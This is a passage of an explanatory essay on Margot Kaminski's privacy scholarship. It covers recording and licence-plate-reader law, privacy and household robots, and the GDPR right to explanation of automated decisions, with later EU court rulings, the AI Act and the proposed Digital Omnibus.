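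Under federal eavesdropping law and in most states, a conversation can be recorded with one participant's consent, so a participant may record it secretly but an outsider may not plant a microphone. About a dozen states require everyone's consent. In practice, this means people must be given notice, so a caller who hears that a company is recording can hang up. The one-party rule is based on the idea that speakers accept the risk that the other person will repeat what they say, but that is different from accepting the risk of an exact recording. The all-party rule therefore fits Kaminski's theory better, but it also restricts more recording.

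Automated licence plate readers are a harder case. They photograph passing cars, convert the plates into text and store each plate with a time and place. A single sighting reveals no secret, since the law requires drivers to display their plates, but a database of sightings can show that a car visits a clinic every Tuesday. Notice does little to help drivers, who can't lawfully cover their plates. The better argument for regulation is that people might avoid the clinic or a political meeting if they knew a company was logging every car outside.

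Utah restricted most private use of license plate readers in 2013. In February 2014, Digital Recognition Network, which gathers plate images through cameras on repossession agents' cars, and its partner Vigilant Solutions sued the state. They argued that the First Amendment protects photographing what is in plain view on a public street, including license plates. Utah amended the law before any court ruled on the claim, which allowed the companies to resume collecting plate data. Kaminski's two accounts of the amended law differ slightly. According to the 2015 essay *Robots in the Home*, it applies only to law enforcement. According to the longer article, companies may collect and sell plate data and keep it for nine months.

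The same company sued Arkansas that June. A federal appeals court dismissed that case because the officials the company had sued did not enforce the law, so neither lawsuit established whether scanning plates is speech. Utah's retreat illustrates the practical problem that Kaminski describes, because a state that can't say whom a plate database hurts, or how, will struggle to defend a law against one.

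### Privacy as a protection for speech

Kaminski argues that privacy laws also protect speech, because people say less when they think someone is recording them. Lawyers usually present cases like Utah's as a conflict between privacy and speech. The Supreme Court accepted part of her argument in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had intercepted a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials during a pay dispute, and a radio host played the tape. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the host, who had played no part in the interception and was broadcasting a matter of public concern. But it also recognised free-speech interests on both sides, because the fear of disclosure can discourage private speech.

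Judge Richard Posner made a similar point in his dissent in *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a case in which the ACLU wanted to record police officers at work in public. Illinois made it a crime to record any conversation without everyone's consent, even one that nobody had tried to keep private. Posner argued that a crime victim, an informant or an injured person may speak to an officer on the street and not want a bystander to have the recording. The majority ruled for the ACLU, concluding that the statute "restricts far more speech than necessary to protect legitimate privacy interests" (quoted in LLRX's *Cameras in the Streets*, 2014).

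Posner identified a real harm, but the Illinois law was a bad way to reduce it. The law covered an officer shouting at a crowd as well as a victim whispering to a detective. A court that took boundary management seriously could protect the victim's conversation and still rule for the ACLU, because an officer giving orders in public has made no attempt to limit who hears them.

### The right to record

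*Alvarez* is one of several appeals court decisions that recognise a First Amendment right to record images and sound, especially of officials in public. The Supreme Court declined to review *Alvarez*. In *Privacy and the Right to Record*, Kaminski (2017) asks how far this right allows for privacy laws.

The article's central claim is that the harms of recording are "situated" in a particular place, because a recorder changes what the place is like for everyone else there. Physical space is rivalrous, so one person's use of it can spoil another's. Courts already let governments manage such conflicts, even when they involve speech. The Supreme Court has upheld limits on loud sound trucks in city streets and on picketing outside a single family's home, and the government did not need to object to the message in either case. Kaminski argues that a state can similarly limit recording in some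 places to preserve what people use them for, including frank conversation.

A rule of this kind governs the act of recording someone, not the later decision to publish the recording. That distinction lets Kaminski keep the strong American protection for publishers that *Bartnicki* confirmed. It also means the theory does not justify every recording law, because a court must still weigh the disturbance in a given place against the value of the recording.

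The noise analogy works well for a visible camera but less well for a hidden one. A loudspeaker disturbs everyone within earshot, while a hidden microphone changes people's behaviour only if they suspect it is there. Kaminski can answer that if secret recording were lawful, people would have to be guarded everywhere. That is plausible, but the harm is then spread across society rather than tied to a particular room. A more direct objection, based on the notice interest from the 2015 article, is that secret recording leads people to misjudge their audience.

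Other scholars give recording more protection. Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?*, which Kaminski cites in the robots essay, argues that collecting data is itself speech under the First Amendment because it creates knowledge. The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which struck down limits on selling and using pharmacy records and described creating information as speech. Marceau and Chen (2016) treat video recording in public as presumptively protected. They extend the right to recording without consent on private property if the person filming is there lawfully and the subject is of public concern. An undercover worker who films cruelty in a slaughterhouse would have a claim under this test.

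Marceau and Chen accept that property rights and reasonable expectations of privacy may justify some limits on recording, and Kaminski does not deny that recording deserves protection. They disagree mainly about where a court should begin, and therefore about who bears the burden when the evidence is thin. Skinner-Thompson (2019), in *Recording as Heckling*, is closer to Kaminski, treating both recording and the effort to stay private as expression. On this view, recording people who are trying to stay private is like drowning out a speaker by heckling, which the state may sometimes restrain.

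Two later rulings on secret recording are a rough test of the theory. In December 2020 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that Massachusetts could not ban secret recording of the police. Janes and Coleman (2021), in *A Right to Record the Police*, welcomed the decision because secret recordings help social movements expose misconduct. In January 2025 the full Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that generally requires people to tell others before recording a face-to-face conversation. The law already exempted open recording of police in public. The court accepted that the state has a significant interest in people knowing when someone is recording them, which is very close to Kaminski's notice interest.

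The rulings rest on different statutes and do not entirely agree, but together they suggest a workable distinction. Notice matters a great deal to a private person deciding what to say, but less to an officer using public authority, who should behave the same with or without a camera and may try to stop a recording after learning of it.

### Objections and Calo's alternative

One objection to any theory based on people's reactions is that once people get used to cameras, they will stop changing their behaviour, and the harm may seem to disappear. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) turns this into a criticism of privacy law in general. The law sets its limits by what people expect, so as people gradually get used to being watched, surveillance can keep growing even while privacy statutes become stronger.

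This criticism partly applies to Kaminski's theory. A notice rule may speed up habituation, since people who see a hundred camera signs a week soon stop reading them. But habituation does not restore the ability to manage boundaries. A worker who has given up private conversations in an office full of microphones may no longer react to them, but has still lost the ability to talk privately there. The criticism does less damage to the case for keeping some places free of surveillance than to the case for notice, provided that legislators set the limits before people have adapted.

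Ryan Calo, who replied to the article in *Managing Boundary Management* (2016), had already defined privacy harm differently. *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010) divides it into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of observation, such as the anxiety of believing that someone is listening. Objective harm is the unanticipated or forced use of information about a person against them.

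A hidden camera shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose a landlord films a tenant, never uses the footage and never gets caught. The tenant feels no anxiety and suffers no adverse use, so neither of Calo's categories clearly applies. On Kaminski's definition, the harm happened when the landlord recorded the tenant, because the tenant mistakenly behaved as if alone. That matches most people's sense of the case and explains why a state would punish the landlord. But Calo's definition gives a court something to measure, while a misjudged boundary with no further consequences is hard to value.

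Calo has continued to argue for a more precise idea of privacy. In *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, Angel and Calo (2024) complain that the field gave up on defining its subject and now studies whatever courts and scholars choose to call privacy, from consumer manipulation to algorithmic bias. Their main target is Daniel Solove's taxonomy. *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove 2026) replies by defending the treatment of privacy as a group of different things with family resemblances. Kaminski's 2015 article doesn't depend on which side is right, because it has to explain only what is wrong with one kind of conduct, and boundary management could be one of the things Solove groups together as privacy.

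### Robots in the home

Kaminski published the robots essay in 2015, after moving from Yale to Ohio State University. In it, she thanks Balkin for co-teaching their seminar on artificial intelligence and robotics, and Calo for welcoming her into the field of robotics law. Calo (2015) in turn thanks both Balkin and Kaminski in a paper on robotics that the essay discusses.

That paper names three essential qualities of robots: they have bodies, they behave in ways their makers did not specify, and people respond to them as social beings. Kaminski replies that which qualities matter depends on the area of law. For privacy in the home, she lists four: robots sense and share large amounts of data, move around, invite trust, and process information unpredictably. Having a body matters mainly because it lets a robot enter a room or seem like company.

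A care robot that lifts an elderly patient has to sense where the patient is, and it may send that data to its maker for processing. The essay's main question is whether an owner who lets the robot into the bedroom has also agreed to the recording. The ordinary tools of boundary management all work badly here because the robot is already inside the walls, its data may last indefinitely, and its friendly face can encourage people to confide in it even though its maker has done nothing to earn their trust.

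American law is inconsistent about recordings that the robot shares with its maker. Police might obtain them from the maker without a warrant, because under the "third-party doctrine" people generally have no constitutional expectation of privacy in information they have voluntarily given to a company. But sharing also gives the owner some protection if the maker misuses the recordings, because a company that holds a customer's data has duties to protect it. The Federal Trade Commission holds companies to their privacy promises and sometimes also acts against privacy policies that are themselves unfair.

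The law treats deception just as unevenly. Police need no warrant to use what a suspect told a false friend. But reporters who posed as patients to enter a fake doctor's home office lost a privacy case in the Ninth Circuit. A robot that wins people's trust for its maker's benefit might break consumer law, while a court might treat the same robot as an informant if it worked for the police. Kaminski suggests a diary as a competing analogy, which would give the robot's owner more protection.

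Some cases do separate permission to enter from permission to record. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that a police officer may walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may, but may not bring a drug-sniffing dog to investigate. In a California case, a crash victim had a privacy claim over the recording of her words even though she knew a nurse could hear them. This distinction is the most useful one for household robots because it lets an owner accept a machine's help without accepting everything its sensors can do. It doesn't settle what happens to guests, who may not have accepted the machine's help or its sensors.

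Kaminski expected the Supreme Court to narrow the third-party doctrine, and it did in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). That decision generally requires police to get a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, even though a phone company holds them. The Court left the older cases on bank records and dialled numbers in place, so *Carpenter* helps the robot's owner but doesn't settle whether the doctrine covers the robot's data.

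Some robots give their owners no way to enter privacy choices, and a written privacy policy does little to help a child talking to a doll. Kaminski therefore suggests general data privacy laws that cover more than recording. They would be based on the Fair Information Practices, principles from the 1970s that limit what organisations may collect and how they may use it, and that give individuals a part in the process. She contrasts the American patchwork of laws for separate industries with the European Union's single approach. Boundary management explains why people should know that a robot is recording them, but it offers much less guidance once a company uses the recording to make a decision about them.

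## Automated decisions and the right to explanation

In 2019 Kaminski published two articles on the decisions companies make about people using the data they hold. The European Union already regulated such decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and covers banks, employers and most other organisations that use personal data. Kaminski wanted American readers to know about the European law. In an August 2018 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, she wrote that the American conversation about regulating algorithms took place largely in a "policy vacuum".

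### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13 and 14 require a company that collects data from someone, or obtains it elsewhere, to tell that person if it will use the data to make significant decisions automatically. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information later. In each case the company must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

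Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person or affect them about as seriously. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must provide safeguards, including at least the person's right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

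None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding on their own. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation, meaning a right to information about how an automated decision about them was made.

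### The dispute

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that people have only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. A company gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so it cannot give reasons for a decision. Article 15 uses the same words, although people can invoke it after a decision. The drafting history also supports their reading, because the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text and the negotiators left it in the recital. They warned that the law could prove "toothless" and proposed ways to strengthen it.

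Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". In their view, information is meaningful only if it lets people exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also thought their opponents distinguished too sharply between explaining a system and explaining a decision, since someone who knows a model's rules and their own data can work out the result. That is true of a simple scoring table, but it helps little with a model that combines thousands of variables.

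Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to explanation was a poor remedy even if it existed. The law is unclear about when anyone can use it, and the explanations computer scientists can produce may not be the kind the law requires. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people believe they control a system because they have been given an explanation of it. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have data erased, certification schemes, and the assessments companies must make before risky processing.

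Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about the recital, since negotiators presumably have a reason when they keep a phrase out of the binding text. But their reading makes the right to contest a decision hard to use, because people who don't know why a company turned them down can object but have little basis for arguing that the decision was wrong.

### Kaminski's reading

Kaminski (2019) begins *The Right to Explanation, Explained* with how courts and regulators interpret European data protection law. The GDPR's articles are binding but often vague. Courts use the recitals to interpret them, and data protection authorities publish guidelines on how they understand both. The recitals and guidelines are soft law, meaning they are not binding but influence how people read the articles. A company would be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because the authorities that write them also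 investigate companies and impose fines.

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, which could mean that a company may automate freely until someone objects. In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which the national authorities then worked together, instead treated the article as a general prohibition with exceptions. Under the guidelines, a company also cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, because the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

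Kaminski notes that Article 22 introduces its list of safeguards with the words "at least", so the list can be longer. Recital 71 names an explanation as one addition. According to the guidelines, people can challenge a decision only if they understand how the company made it and on what basis. On this reading, the right to explanation exists so that people can contest decisions, and this purpose also determines how much a company has to disclose.

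Under the guidelines, a company should describe the categories of data it uses, why it considers them relevant, how it builds a profile from them and how the profile affects the decision. It does not have to publish its code, but it must explain these things in terms the person can understand, even if the model is complex.

Finally, Kaminski argues that the debate over the right to explanation "obscured" a much larger system of algorithmic accountability, meaning legal duties on those who use algorithms to make decisions about people. The GDPR also requires companies to assess the impact of risky processing, build data protection into their systems and answer to regulators with powers of investigation. This neglect seems to have continued. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) found no earlier study of the right to explanation in relation to Article 25, which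 sets out the duty to build in data protection.

Kaminski's argument is weakest in its reliance on the guidelines. Veale and Edwards (2018), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, observed that the authorities' draft seemed to focus more on exploring new avenues than on resolving conflicts between the recitals and the articles. The authorities explained why people need reasons but did not declare that Recital 71 creates a right to them. Kaminski was suitably cautious in 2018, writing that the latest guidance "appears to agree" with the scholars who believed in the right.

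### Why individual rights are not enough

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) explains why accountability needs both individual rights and general oversight. She sorts concerns about algorithms into three kinds. Instrumental concerns are about bad results, such as error and bias. Dignitary concerns are about respect for people's dignity and autonomy. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasons behind a decision are legitimate. For example, if a lender finds that owners of a certain phone repay their loans less often, the prediction may be accurate, but a borrower can still object to being refused a loan because of the phone they own.

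An appeal lets one borrower make that objection but is unlikely to reveal that the lender's model also treats thousands of others unfairly. An audit might reveal the pattern but does not give the borrower a hearing. Kaminski therefore combines individual due process with "collaborative governance", in which regulators set broad aims and work out the details with companies. This makes sense when companies understand the technology better than regulators do, but it also gives companies a chance to write rules that suit them.

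In the Jotwell review, Kaminski's main criticism of Edwards and Veale was that they dismissed individual transparency too quickly. The tools they preferred rely on companies to assess and certify themselves, and the GDPR does not require companies to publish their impact assessments. Without some public oversight, Kaminski wrote, such a system "may be subject to capture", a risk she had earlier identified in the trade advisory committees. *Binary Governance* makes the point more strongly, predicting that collaborative regulation will fail without accountability to the public and to the people it affects. It argues that individual rights can supply some legitimacy where that accountability is missing.

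Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, accept Kaminski's method of reading the GDPR together with its soft law, but they expect much less from individuals. They want institutions to justify their whole decision-making process, including its commercial aims, to regulators with the expertise and power to challenge it. Explaining a decision to one person who has little expertise or power cannot achieve this. Gillis and Simons are right that individuals are badly placed to detect systematic unfairness. But Edwards and Veale concede that data protection authorities often lack money and staff. An authority in that position depends on complaints to know where to look, and people can make better complaints when they have received reasons.

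In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri present the impact assessment as a link between individual rights and systemic regulation. A bank that has recorded how it built and tested a model has much of the material it needs to explain the model's decisions later.

A more basic objection comes from philosophy. *No right to an explanation*, by Karlan and Kugelberg, argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Although this doesn't affect what EU law requires, it challenges Kaminski's dignitary concern, which she relies on to show that explanations matter even when they don't improve the decisions.

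### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses an online loan application without any employee looking at it. The bank says it needs to automate these decisions to offer loan contracts.

The applicant's rights begin before the refusal. When the bank collects the application, it must tell the applicant that software will make the decision, describe the logic in general terms and explain the possible consequences. If the bank gets data from a credit bureau, the applicant should learn about that too.

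After the refusal, the applicant makes an access request under Article 15. The bank's reply includes an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone with a similar name. The GDPR has a separate right to correct inaccurate data, and Kaminski was surprised that Edwards and Veale had not discussed it.

An applicant refused by a bank needs to know whether a particular bill affected the decision. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, Douglas (2025) gives the example of a bank that uses a decision tree and can trace the path from income, employment history and credit history to the refusal. Douglas contrasts this with more complex models, which engineers can explain only by approximating their behaviour. Douglas warns that the approximation may be wrong and concludes that the law should limit full automation to models people can interpret.

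That conclusion is broader than this case requires. The bank can remove the phone bill from the application and run the model again. If the model then approves the loan, the applicant knows that the bill made the difference, however complicated the model is. The test does not show whether the model is fair in general, but it gives the applicant what they need for an appeal.

The applicant can then contest the refusal before an employee who has the power to reverse it. They have no right to the loan, and the bank may still refuse for another lawful reason. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give reasons for refusing credit, so Kaminski's "policy vacuum" describes loans less accurately than most other decisions.

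### The courts

National courts soon began to interpret the GDPR as requiring explanations. In March 2021, an Amsterdam court relied on Article 15, read in light of Article 22, to require the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022).

The EU Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had merely calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the applicant would have had rights only against the bank, which did not know how the score worked. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article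 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, as the guidelines and Kaminski had.

In February 2025 the Court decided what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

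After this ruling, the view that the GDPR entitles people only to general information about a system is no longer tenable. Like Kaminski, the Court reasoned from the law's purpose, holding that people need an explanation to use their rights under Article 22. But it based the right on the binding text of Article 15, which is closer to Selbst and Powles's argument. Kaminski was right about the result, but soft law turned out to be less essential to it than her account suggested. Edwards and Veale's doubts about the remedy still apply, since the customer had to go through a regulator and several courts over a small phone contract.

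### The AI Act and the reopening of Article 22

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own right to explanation. Under Article 86, people can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI, so a bank cannot avoid it by giving an employee the final say. However, Article 86 does not give people a right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, 2026 amendments delay some of the Act's requirements. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk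 systems, it may take longer to have much effect.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would remove the most obvious challenge to the use of software by the bank in the example, which is that loan officers could do the work.

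National governments resisted part of this plan. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains a compromise that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition but moves the looser test of necessity into a recital. The Council's June draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also contains this recital.

Soft law is working here in the opposite direction from the one Kaminski described. Scholars used Recital 71 to add a protection that Article 22 did not mention, while the governments' new recital would make one of the article's exceptions easier to use. Both rely on the same method of interpretation. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues from the other side of the debate that the governments' approach "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives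 too much power to strict regulators. That may be true of other parts of the package, but a recital that favours automation would leave regulators less room to be strict about Article 22.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The governments agreed on their position on October 21. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and final negotiations cannot start until then. In its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and electronic privacy.

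### Kaminski's later work

After 2019 Kaminski focused on what should happen once a person has an explanation. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), written with Jennifer Urban, argues for an American right to challenge automated decisions, modelled on due process. It compares designs for this right, ranging from detailed rules to loose standards, and from guarantees of procedure alone to guarantees about the substance of the decision. The GDPR leaves much of this open. It gives the loan applicant a right to contest, but sets no deadline for the bank's answer and no standard for the employee who judges the appeal.

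*Humans in the Loop* (2023), written with Rebecca Crootof and Nicholson Price, questions human involvement, the safeguard that Article 22 relies on most. Lawmakers often respond to the faults of algorithms by adding a human, without asking what that person is supposed to do or whether they can do it. An employee who has three minutes for each file and sees a score that looks certain may simply follow it. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski examines the turn to risk regulation in the United States and the EU, and warns that choosing to treat harms as risks has consequences. A regulator that aims to reduce the overall rate of error may do little for a person harmed by an error. In 2025 Kaminski and Malgieri returned to explanations in a study of Article 86.

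In 2018 Kaminski held a Fulbright-Schuman grant to study sensor privacy in the Netherlands and Italy, continuing earlier work on drones and household robots. In the author's note to *Binary Governance*, Kaminski thanks the Fulbright programme and research institutes in Amsterdam and Pisa for time and resources for that project, so the grant for sensor research also supported an article on algorithms. The note lists Kaminski as an affiliated fellow of the ISP. In it, Kaminski also thanks Jack Balkin and Christina Mulligan, with whom Kaminski had taught at Yale, for comments on the article.

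Other connections are inferred from similar ideas. The worry about capture in 2018 and 2019 closely resembles the complaint about trade negotiators, but capture is a standard concern in studies of regulation, so the resemblance doesn't prove that one led to the other. Notice of an automated decision also partly resembles the notice of recording that Kaminski defended in 2015. But while someone who learns of a microphone can stop talking, a loan applicant who learns of an algorithm can't do much about an existing credit history.
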